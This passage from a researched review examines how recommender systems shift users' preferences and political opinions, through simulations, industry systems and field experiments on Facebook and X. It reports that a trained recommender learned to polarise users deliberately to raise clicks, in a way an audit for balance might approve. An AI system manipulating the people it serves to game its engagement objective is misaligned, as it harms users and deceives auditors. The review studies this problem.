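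In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Each article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent. They took this rule from studies, including a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and others, in which exposure to opposing views on social media could increase polarisation.

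They trained the recommender by Q-learning on five users, and it learned a strategy with three phases. It spent most of the first quarter of the session identifying the user's side. In the second quarter it mainly recommended articles from the opposing side, although few users clicked on them. For the second half it switched to articles from the user's own side, which then drew more clicks than they would have at the start. It used mirror-image strategies for left-wing and right-wing users, and did not use a polarising strategy on the centrist, whom the rule did not affect. It followed the same three phases with four users who were not in the training set.

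By a rough calculation, thirty left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks from the strong left user. If seven right-wing articles were enough to push the user to the limit, the session would earn at most 0.7 clicks from those seven and 17.25 from the other 23, or about 18 in all.

Yet a much cruder policy earned about as much as the trained one. It recommended articles at random for the first ten rounds and then stuck with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept arriving at the tampering strategy when a safer one would have served nearly as well. It could also be reassuring, since a company might lose little by giving up tampering. But the crude policy also polarises people a little by accident, because about a third of its random articles would come from the opposing side, and it then benefits from that polarisation. The comparison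 therefore doesn't show how much a policy would earn without polarising people at all.

This strategy is the reverse of a filter bubble, in which people see only their own side. Someone auditing the feed for political balance might approve it because it shows plenty of opposing articles in the second quarter. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) warns that measures of engagement and diversity may not show whether a recommender is working well.

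Kasirzadeh and Evans also considered rewarding the system for the clicks it would have received if the user's opinions had stayed the same. This removes the gain from tampering, but it works badly for someone who becomes interested in politics independently of the system. The system would keep recommending politics as rarely as before, because its reward would still depend on the user's old opinions.

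### Penalising the shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to address both problems. They wanted companies to predict how a new ranker would change users before launching it, and to discourage changes that looked suspicious without preventing all change in people's tastes.

Companies can't observe preferences directly, but they have long records of what they showed people and what people chose. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on such records to estimate each user's preferences at the next step. They assumed that people usually, but not always, choose the item they value most, and adjusted the network until its estimates, combined with this assumption, matched the recorded choices. The network can then simulate how a user would respond to a new ranker. It estimates the user's preferences,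 uses them to draw a choice from the new ranker's list, adds that choice to the history and repeats.

To decide which changes in preferences are suspicious, Carroll and colleagues listed a few "safe shifts" they were willing to trust and measured how far a ranker took users away from them. They did not try to define a bad change. The simplest safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another, which they call the natural preference shift, is how the user's preferences would have changed with a feed of randomly chosen items. They use a random feed as a stand-in for having no recommender because it has no strategy.

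The penalty works by scoring each chosen item against the user's current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed with the random feed. The ranker's new objective is the sum of these three scores, with equal weights. If a ranker turns people into fans of something they would never otherwise have liked, its choices score well on current preferences but badly on the other two.

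The test used simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users with preferences at 80 or 270 degrees chose more predictably, and a ranker could get more engagement from them. Carroll and colleagues compared one-step and long-horizon rankers, with and without the penalty. The table gives the average total over a session, and small differences in the last column come from rounding.

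| Ranker | Engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon ranker got the most engagement, but the items people chose had negative value by their original standards. It had moved almost everyone to one small region of the circle. The one-step ranker moved people in the same direction, but much less. So a ranker may change people even when it has no incentive to, and shortening the horizon reduces the problem without removing it.

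The penalised rankers predictably have the highest sums, because they were trained to increase the sum. Their loss of engagement is more informative. The penalty reduced the long-horizon ranker's engagement by 30 per cent, although Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. In this simulation, a company that switched from one-step ranking to the penalised long-horizon ranker would lose about 8 per cent of its engagement.

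These results assumed perfect knowledge of how users change. When Carroll and colleagues instead trained the rankers on their learned model of users, the penalised ranker still did far better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model ranked the two correctly but badly underestimated the gap, putting the unpenalised ranker's sum at 7.17, more than twice its true value. A company relying on that estimate might have launched the unpenalised ranker anyway.

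The random feed is also an odd standard because nobody uses one, and people who did might change in ways they would regret. The penalty is the same whether a change comes from manipulation, a good argument or a new hobby, so it discourages any change that takes people far from the safe shifts. It also favors people's old preferences over their new ones, and which should count is a moral question that can't be settled from the records.

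### Assumed psychology

All of these experiments used simulated people, and they made different assumptions about how people's preferences change. On Krueger and colleagues' news site, seeing an article makes users more interested in its topic, whereas in Kasirzadeh and Evans's feed, seeing an article from the other side makes users more attached to their own. A recommender that showed right-wing articles to a left-wing user would therefore move that user to the right in the first simulation and to the left in the second. Carroll and colleagues borrowed a third rule from economics, by which people drift towards preferences that are convenient given what they expect to see.

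The incentive appears under all three rules, so it is more credible as a general possibility. But the simulations can't be used to predict what a real system would do to real people, because the direction and size of the change in preferences follow from the rule the researchers chose. Carroll and colleagues also say they designed their environment so that a long-horizon ranker would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will have this property. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* criticises recent models of changing preferences for having little basis in psychology and making implausible predictions.

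The simulated users also never notice that a feed is changing them or try to stop it. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their existing opinions. Such users can limit how far their opinions drift by consuming less, which the platform would prefer they didn't do. This is also a mathematical model, and it doesn't measure how many people behave this way.

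### Long horizons in deployed systems

Companies use long-horizon training, but usually with a much shorter horizon than the argument requires. The best-documented cases are from YouTube. In 2019 its engineers described a recommender that they trained by reinforcement learning and judged by how long people watched. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the recommender controlled only which videos entered the ranking process, not the final page.

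Wu and colleagues describe a later YouTube system that does control ranking. It launched on the watch page and then spread to the home page and Shorts. It learns continuously from what users did over the past few days, and its main reward is satisfaction with the videos watched, not just clicks. It also counts what people do elsewhere on YouTube after leaving a page. When the engineers removed that part, satisfaction from the watch page rose by 0.2 per cent but the overall measure fell by 0.46 per cent. The system's first version beat the previous ranker by 0.21 per cent, and an improved model of how people click added 0.66 per cent.

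Meta's recent system plans less far ahead. Srinivas, He and colleagues (2026) write in *LIGE-GR* that many industrial recommenders still score each item separately. Their system instead plans a list of about ten videos, allowing for repetition, fatigue and the chance that the viewer will stop. It increased time spent by 1.14 per cent on Instagram Reels and 0.72 per cent on Facebook Video. Ten videos may be enough to learn that a funny clip makes people stay for the next one. In the earlier illustration, a change of opinion that took 300 posts produced a gain only after 500, far more than this system plans for.

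Ben Ayed and colleagues trained a recommender to maximise engagement over a whole session, using simulated users whose responses came from an existing one-step model. In a live test on a video platform, the recommender increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81 per cent, a large gain. During each simulated session, the user's record of recent items changed but their general interests stayed fixed. The recommender could therefore learn to order videos well, but it probably had little chance to learn to change lasting interests.

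Kuaishou's recommendation system is the closest deployed example of one that builds attachments. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, trained it to deepen the relationship between a user and a creator, from a first click to a follow and eventually a gift, the stage they describe as "deep, monetizable engagement". In live tests, the system increased both user satisfaction and the platform's profits, by the company's measures. It may have done so by introducing people to creators they were always going to like or by making them fond of creators they would otherwise have ignored, since either would produce more follows and gifts.

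Other companies have pursued longer-term goals with mixed success:

- Spotify tested recommendations chosen for how much people go on listening to something after they discover it. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports large benefits from updating these estimates as early listening data arrive.
- Pinterest tried rewards for later engagement on 1.5 per cent of its home feed traffic for three to four weeks, and found significant gains, according to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026).
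- Kuaishou increased its daily users by 0.069 per cent with a method that made recommendations more diverse. *ConAlign* (2026) attributes the gain to interests that biased training had suppressed, and adds that most changes to mature recommenders have negligible or even negative effects on long-term engagement.

The Kuaishou result is some evidence against the idea that the easiest way to keep users is to narrow their interests. Reinforcement learning is also still awkward to use. Ben Ayed and colleagues say it is rare on the largest platforms because it is costly and risky to introduce, and *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking* (2026) mentions high computing costs, instability and short horizons. These obstacles are practical, and companies have a commercial reason to overcome them.

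Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how far recommenders shift preferences in undesirable or manipulative ways in practice. No study since appears to have found a live recommender that had learned to do this. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the companies' tests measured engagement, retention or satisfaction, and all three can rise whether a system serves people's tastes better or changes them.

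A company could test this better by randomly assigning some users to a long-horizon ranker and others to a one-step ranker for several months. It would survey both groups about their interests and opinions before and after, then show everyone the same feed for a while. If the long-horizon group had changed more and now engaged more with the shared feed, the ranker would have gained by changing them. Researchers would still need to check whether it had singled out the users who were easiest to change, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender did when it left the centrist alone.

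## How does influence on individuals become division between groups?

A feed can divide two groups by pushing their members' opinions in opposite directions, even if each push is small. Researchers study this with opinion-dynamics models, which represent an opinion as a number and update it by a fixed rule. In a typical model, each person's opinion moves part of the way towards what the feed shows them and part of the way towards their contacts' opinions. A feed can also divide groups without changing anyone's opinion, by affecting what each group reads, what people post and what each side believes about the other.

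### Two groups that start close together

Suppose that opinions about a new tax run from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour). One group starts at +0.1 and the other at −0.1. In each round, everyone moves a tenth of the way towards the content the feed recommends (all the numbers are invented):

new opinion = 0.9 × old opinion + 0.1 × recommended content

If the feed shows each group only its own extreme, the supporters move from 0.10 to 0.19 in the first round, and their distance from the extreme shrinks by a tenth in every round. After 20 rounds, the supporters are near +0.89 and the opponents are near −0.89.

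Now suppose that 40 per cent of what each group sees comes from the other extreme. The supporters' average recommendation is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, so they settle near +0.2, and the opponents settle near −0.2. The groups end up much closer than in the previous case, but the gap is still twice what it was at the start. Keeping the gap at its starting size would take 45 per cent of content from the other side, and closing it would take 50 per cent.

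Contacts in the other group can limit how far a feed moves people's opinions. Suppose that in each round people also move a tenth of the way towards the average opinion of their contacts, and that a fifth of those contacts belong to the other group. Even if the feed shows each group only its own extreme, the groups settle near +0.71 and −0.71 instead of drifting all the way to +1 and −1. If everyone's contacts are in their own group, the groups do drift all the way. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, warn that varied recommendations may have little effect on people who mostly talk to those who agree with them.

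De Pasquale and colleagues use a similar two-group example, in which the recommender shows each user the extreme nearer to their own view because users engage with what they agree with. They then replaced some of its choices with random content in a simulation of 100 users over 30 rounds. More random content reduced both polarisation and engagement. That trade-off depends on the assumption that people engage only with what they agree with, and the researchers acknowledge that people also engage with content that offends or enrages them. The replies on X fit that description, so a real feed might lose less engagement than the simulation did by showing opposing content, though the remaining engagement could consist of quarrels.

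### How much engagement can a platform safely reward?

*Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) uses control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems that change over time, to study a recommender that takes its effect on opinions into account. In the model, a person's opinion depends on their contacts, their own underlying beliefs, their opinions on related topics and the recommended content. Without the recommender, opinions in the model always settle into a stable state.

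The recommender tries to keep a total cost as low as possible over unlimited time. Engagement lowers the cost. Extreme opinions raise it, and so do strong recommendations, moving people away from where they would have settled, and showing very different content to people who are connected. A simplified version for one person and one topic shows how these terms interact:

cost = −e × (x × u) + p × x² + s × u²

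Here x is the person's opinion and u is the stance of the recommended content. The product x × u stands for engagement, which is high when both are extreme in the same direction. The weights e, p and s set the importance of engagement, extreme opinions and strong recommendations.

For any opinion x, the recommendation that minimizes the recommender's loss is u = ex/(2s), which leaves a loss of (p − e²/(4s)) × x². If the bracket is positive, the recommender does best when opinions are moderate, but if it is negative, the recommender does better as the person becomes more extreme. With p and s both set to 1, the bracket turns negative when e passes 2. Because e is squared, doubling the reward for engagement (e) quadruples the penalty on extreme opinions (p) needed to keep the bracket positive.

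Mariano and Frasca prove a version of this condition for a whole network. If it holds, there is exactly one best policy, and opinions settle down under it. If it fails, some systems still behave well, but the objective no longer guarantees it, and the paper gives three examples of what can go wrong:

- The engagement reward exactly cancels the penalties as long as the recommender shows a user content more than twice as extreme as the user's present opinion. The recommender then pays nothing however extreme the user becomes, and the opinion grows without limit.
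- The best policy steadies the user's opinion on one topic but lets the opinion on another grow without limit.
- No best policy exists, because the recommender can always get closer to the lowest possible cost but never reach it.

In *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) add a penalty for recommending content far from a user's present view. They describe two further failures that can arise when people have fixed underlying beliefs. In one, the recommender can adjust for those beliefs, but opinions still grow more and more extreme. In the other, no steady adjustment exists. They suggest that platforms treat the conditions as "design guardrails" when choosing weights.

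These results are about extreme opinions more than division. The polarisation penalty depends on each person's distance from zero, so a community that unanimously holds +0.9 receives the same penalty as one split between +0.9 and −0.9. In the extended paper's example with ten connected users, the average opinion keeps growing more extreme while the differences between users stay bounded, so all ten move toward the same extreme. An excessive engagement reward divides people in this model only if something else, such as their starting opinions or their contacts, sends them in different directions.

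### Different reading without a change of mind

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) models a feedback loop that changes what groups read but not their opinions. In the model, people arrive one at a time and see a ranked list of ten articles about the same event, from outlets that range from far left to far right. Each person clicks on one article and may then like or share it. A click earns the article one point, a like or share earns extra points, and articles with more points appear higher on the next person's list. The platform controls how many extra points a like or share earns and how separate the rankings are for left-wing, centrist and right-wing users.

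To find out how people use such lists, the researchers showed 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of articles on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Each step up the list made an article about 9 per cent more likely to get a click, so the top article was roughly twice as likely to get one as an equally appealing article at the bottom. People preferred articles from their own side. Those with extreme views said they would like or share about half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for everyone else.

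A second experiment, with 1,534 people, used lists that changed as people clicked. Some participants saw a shared ranking that counted only clicks, while others saw a separate ranking for their political group, in which a like or share added 100 points. The researchers ran each version three times for each of the four topics, with about 250 people per run.

With separate rankings and rewards for likes and shares, left-wing and right-wing participants clicked on their own side's extreme articles about 20 per cent more often. Their clicks on centrist articles fell by 15 to 20 per cent, while centrist participants' choices did not change significantly. Centrist articles ranked 2.4 on average in the shared ranking, but 3.9 in the left-wing ranking and 5.5 in the right-wing one.

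The two settings reinforce each other. Left-wing and right-wing clicks partly cancel out in a shared ranking, but not in separate ones. The reward for likes and shares then gives more influence to the people with the strongest views. With a 100-point bonus, a click from someone who likes or shares half the time is worth 51 points on average, compared with 36 from someone who does so 35 per cent of the time. Moderate members then find the more extreme articles near the top and click on them more often. Each participant saw only one list per topic, so the shift came from the rankings and not from a gradual change in anyone's politics.

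The second experiment always changed both settings together, so it can't separate their effects. In simulations based on the first experiment, personalisation had the larger effect. The results also varied by topic. The increase in extreme reading was not statistically significant for climate change, and the gap between left-wing and right-wing reading did not grow for gender policies. Each version had only three runs per topic, so the statistical tests had to rely on clicks within the same run, which aren't independent. The results held when the researchers grouped the clicks into blocks of 10 to 50.

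Real personalisation can be much milder than three entirely separate rankings. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, 2025) reanalysed the Twitter feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023. Seeing the same accounts was more weakly correlated with sharing the same politics in the algorithmic feed (0.06) than in the chronological one (0.15). At least then, the accounts people had chosen to follow separated the two sides more than the algorithm did.

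A community can also become more one-sided because people leave, which an outsider might mistake for members changing their minds. De Pasquale and colleagues simulated a platform with 495 users from one group and 505 from another, where users who received no recommendation left. Users in the first group had a 40 per cent chance of receiving a recommendation, compared with 50 per cent in the second. New users tended to resemble those already there, and the first group shrank to a small minority.

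### Creators learn what travels

The ranking also affects what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that engagement ranking is a "selection environment" in which posters learn which messages are rewarded, and the supply of posts changes for everyone. A short experiment that changes some users' feeds would miss most of this effect, because users in both groups see posts from the same supply.

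There is good evidence that hostile posts get more attention. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, accounts that posted more agitating content gained more visibility when users switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one. According to *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, tweets by members of Congress that mentioned either party got more retweets the more toxic they were. Liberals responded to toxicity much more strongly than conservatives did. Both findings are correlations, and a toxic tweet may also be retweeted because it is about a dramatic event.

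Many creators believe that algorithms reward provocation and say they act on that belief. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites earlier research in which some creators changed their content because they thought algorithms favoured provocative material. Some also kept toxic comments under their posts, hoping for wider reach. *The Pin of Shame* (2025) found creators who pinned hostile comments to the top of the page, partly because they thought the algorithm would reward any engagement. Even if these creators are wrong about the algorithm, their audiences still see the hostile comments.

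Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From Likes to Trusts*, report that ordinary users also learn quickly that attention-grabbing posts earn likes, even when the posts are inaccurate. For people who enjoy making others angry, angry replies are also a reward. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) models such people mathematically and finds that this reward leads them to produce more toxic content.

The European parties' own accounts of making their posts more negative after Facebook's 2018 ranking change remain the most direct evidence that a ranking changed what creators post. None of the studies above changed the ranking for whole communities, which would be a better test because creators have little reason to adapt if only a few of their followers see a different feed.

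### A loud minority

People may also misjudge a group because its most hostile members post the most. Suppose that 3 people in a community of 100 write 20 hostile posts each, and the other 97 write one friendly post each. Hostile posts are then 60 of the 157, or 38 per cent. If the ranking algorithm shows hostile posts twice as often as friendly ones, they make up 55 per cent of the feed. A reader who judges the community by this feed would conclude that most of its members are hostile, although only 3 per cent are.

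*Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which 1,090 participants consistently and substantially overestimated the number of such users. PsyPost's *Americans systematically overestimate how many social media users contribute to harmful online* quotes the researchers' conclusion that people don't realise how much of this content comes from a small, prolific group. The studies covered only two kinds of harmful behaviour on two platforms. *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* notes that people see political conversations as far more hostile online than offline, although some research finds that hateful posts are a small share of the total.

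The psychologist Jay Van Bavel goes further in *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), arguing that platforms have misled the public about what most people think by amplifying a small set of extreme voices. The argument is plausible, but Lee and colleagues asked about social media users in general, not political opponents, and did not compare people who had seen different rankings. Prolific posters would dominate a chronological feed too, and people may get the same impression from the news. So it is still an inference that ranking makes each side overestimate the other's hostility. The closest support comes from Milli and colleagues, who found that the tweets Twitter's algorithm picked made readers feel worse about their political opponents.

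If the inference is right, the mistake could reinforce itself, though only argument supports this further step. People who think the other side is mostly hostile may respond with hostility or stop talking to it, which would make the hostile minority on each side even more prominent.

### Follows that outlast the ranking

*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, a paper in *Nature*, describes an experiment in which users who stopped using X's algorithm kept following accounts they had found through it. Lawfare discussed the paper with its co-author Philine Widmer.

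In the two-group example, if new follows reduced the share of contacts from the other side from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, the groups would settle further apart, near +0.91 and −0.91 instead of +0.71 and −0.71. There is experimental evidence that follows persist, but this wider effect on the community comes only from the model.

### What the models leave out

As with the simulations of single users, the predictions depend heavily on the update rule. The two-group example assumed that opposing content attracts people, and when it made up 40 per cent of what supporters saw, they stood near +0.19 after 20 rounds. If they ignored it instead, they would reach about +0.74 and still be moving towards their extreme. If it annoyed them and pushed them towards that extreme, they would reach +0.89, the same as if they had never seen the other side. A platform that mixed in opposing content could therefore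 reduce polarisation or have no effect.

The timescale is just as uncertain. If people moved a thousandth of the way in each round instead of a tenth, the supporters would have gone only from 0.10 to 0.12 after 20 rounds, and would need about 2,100 rounds to reach 0.89. A round in the model also has no defined length, and could represent a post, a day or a month.

Few of these models use data from real communities. Mariano and Frasca assume that the platform knows everyone's opinions and that the network never changes. D'Ignazi and colleagues did measure how people click, but their participants were paid, had to choose one article from each list and saw only controversial news. A single scale also describes people's opinions crudely. Someone who wants both wide gun ownership and strict background checks might be placed in the middle, next to someone who has no opinion about guns.

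None of these models includes hostility. They measure distances between opinions or between reading habits, which are closer to issue polarisation than to affective polarisation. Two groups whose opinions settle close together, at +0.2 and −0.2, might still detest each other.

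## Do real feeds change political beliefs and hostility?

Field experiments show that a feed can shift some of its users' political opinions and feelings, but the shifts are small, and the largest trials detected none. In these experiments, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a feed they already use and survey them later. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a clear difference at the end probably comes from the feed. Researchers can therefore measure how much real people's opinions and feelings change, and in which direction, which the simulations had to assume.

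### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest trials ran around the November 2020 US presidential election. Outside academics designed them with researchers from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

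Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested a chronological feed for three months in samples of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. On both platforms, people with the chronological feed saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, whose share of the Facebook feed rose by nearly two percentage points from a base of under three per cent. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The chronological feed did not significantly change issue polarisation, affective polarisation or political knowledge on either platform.

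Another trial removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. According to IDDP's *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), these users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on less partisan news. Their political attitudes did not detectably change, but they knew less about the news. Guess told Princeton SPIA that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. So a platform that suppressed resharing to limit misinformation might leave its users less informed overall.

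Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether people become more extreme by hearing mostly from their own side. They first measured what American adults saw on Facebook. The median user got 50.4 per cent of their content from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7 per cent from sources on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

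The researchers then moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of some of their 23,377 volunteers, from 24 September to 23 December. Those sources' share of the feed fell to 36.2 per cent, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group. Politically neutral sources filled most of the gap, so we can learn little from the trial about the effect of seeing many more opposing views. Participants became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they did see. Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on eight outcomes they had chosen in advance, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

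They could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on each outcome. All three trials were more precise for affective polarisation, with margins of error of about 0.03 or 0.04 SD. Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 1.1 SD in forty years, or a little under 0.03 SD a year, so the trials could have missed an effect about as large as a year of that growth. If the same effect recurred every three months, it would add up to several times the national trend.

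### Facebook's emergency measures

Facebook did not use its normal ranking for part of the study period. After the election, it introduced emergency measures against false claims of fraud, including the ranking change behind the "nicer news feed". These measures changed the control group's feed, but the ranking change could not affect the chronological feed, which doesn't use ranking weights.

Bagchi and colleagues raised this objection in a 2024 letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They argued that the emergency measures had reduced the misinformation the control group saw. Readers of the chronological-feed trial might therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed would.

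The objection doesn't invalidate the experiment, because both groups lived through the same election and random assignment still allows a fair comparison between a chronological feed and Facebook's ranking as it was that autumn. But the result is weaker evidence about normal times. Nyhan and colleagues, for example, measured all their survey outcomes after the election, when the control group's feed may have been unusually calm. That would have made it harder to find any harm from the ranking.

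### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta trials all took something away from people who were already used to Facebook's or Instagram's algorithm. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the opposite change, turning the algorithm on for people who had been using a chronological feed. X lets users choose between the two feeds, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other without X's cooperation. The main sample was 4,965 American users, who spent an average of seven weeks on their assigned feed in the summer of 2023.

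Before the trial, 76 per cent of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 per cent used the chronological one. The trial randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds with equal probability. This created two experiments. The first tested the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed (in groups of 626 and 580), and the second tested the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who had started on the algorithmic feed.

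The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched and those who didn't. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the feed had no effect.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 (p = 0.023) | +0.9 (p = 0.40) |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (p = 0.022) | −1.0 (p = 0.45) |
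| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 (p = 0.009) | −0.8 (p = 0.61) |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 (p = 0.024) | −1.6 (p = 0.23) |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 (p = 0.025) | +0.2 (p = 0.86) |
| Follows political activists | +2.3 (p = 0.061) | −0.7 (p = 0.34) |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, about 25 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. The p-values for single questions are not very low for a survey that asked so many. Stronger evidence comes from an index in which Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (p = 0.004).

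Switching the algorithm off moved the index 0.02 SD in the conservative direction, with a margin of error of about 0.04. If switching it off simply reversed the effect of switching it on, the index should have moved about 0.12 SD in the opposite direction. The sample was three times as large as the one for switching on, so the trial would probably have detected an effect that large.

Neither change significantly affected a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation. People who switched the algorithm on came to hold somewhat more conservative views on the news of the day, but they didn't change parties or dislike the other party more.

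The conservative shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unaffected, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. If so, switching the algorithm on may have moved the parties further apart on these issues. The index wouldn't show this because it measures how conservative people's answers are, not how far apart the parties are.

### Accounts that stay in the feed

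Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching the algorithm off had no effect because people kept following the accounts they had found through it. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in some participants' algorithmic and chronological feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feed, compared with 14.6 per cent of the chronological one. Posts from political activists made up 27.3 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent, and posts from news organisations made up 11.3 per cent, compared with 26.7 per cent.

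People who switched the algorithm on then followed more conservative activists (by 0.18 SD, p = 0.010). The researchers calculated that, given the accounts these people now followed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would be 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. If they later turned the algorithm off, they would therefore still see much of what it had introduced.

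People who switched the algorithm off followed much the same kinds of accounts as those who kept it on, which fits this explanation. A trial that removes an algorithm after years of use may therefore find no effect, even if the algorithm once changed people's opinions. This could help explain the null result from Meta's chronological feeds.

Still, Gauthier and colleagues didn't test the whole explanation. Nobody in the trial switched the algorithm on and then off again, and fewer than half of those who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see which accounts they followed. The researchers also couldn't separate the effect of new activists from that of the loss of news, which was a much larger change. Even in the algorithmic feed, liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one, so quantity alone can't explain the conservative shift.

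People who start on a chronological feed may also respond differently, because they deliberately chose it. They were slightly older than the other participants, more likely to have a degree and more frequent users of X. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups might differ in ways the study couldn't measure, such as a desire for control.

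### Moving hostile posts up and down

An algorithmic feed and a chronological one differ in many ways. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed mainly one thing, the amount of hostile political content people saw on X. Their ten-day trial had 1,256 participants and ran in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. *Science* published the paper in November 2025.

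In the trial described in the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed and sent it to a server. There, a large language model scored each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile.

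For the first three days, the extension changed nothing, to give the researchers a baseline. For the next seven days, in one experiment with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a random half. In a separate experiment with 529 people, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds to the feeds of a random half. In each experiment, the other half served as a control group and saw an unchanged feed.

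Piccardi and colleagues used a feeling thermometer to ask participants how warmly they felt towards the opposing party. People who saw fewer hostile posts ended the trial 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (p = 0.035), and people who saw more ended it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (p = 0.036). Each result alone is only just statistically significant, but chance would rarely produce both, in separate groups and in the predicted directions. The researchers found no sign that Democrats and Republicans responded differently.

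Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with about three years of change in American affective polarisation. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that a two-degree change might look small but is meaningful in this field. The three-year comparison is a little generous, because the researchers took their final measurement the day after the trial and the change might have faded within weeks, while the national trend has lasted for decades. Their released data files also show that the final survey asked only about the opposing party, so it measured just one side of affective polarisation.

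The size of the effects also doesn't correspond very well to the change in exposure to hostile content. One experiment reduced exposure by 91 per cent and the other raised it by 23 per cent, but feelings changed by about the same amount in both. The added posts may have been unusually provocative, or the true effects may differ more than the estimates do, since the margins of error were around two degrees.

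Emotions also changed during the trial. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness nearly 4 points lower. People who saw more hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points higher and their sadness about 4 points higher. Calm and excitement did not change. In the survey after the trial, no emotion differed significantly.

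Accounts of the effect on engagement differ. The preprint found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. But The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that, in the published version, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* adds that they saw fewer posts but engaged with them at slightly higher rates. A platform that made this change would probably lose some activity, though perhaps not much.

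The preprint also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. So ranking by engagement may spread hostility partly by promoting politics in general. Promoting politics can't be the whole explanation, since Milli and colleagues found more hostility even among the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose.

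### Thinking that others are hostile

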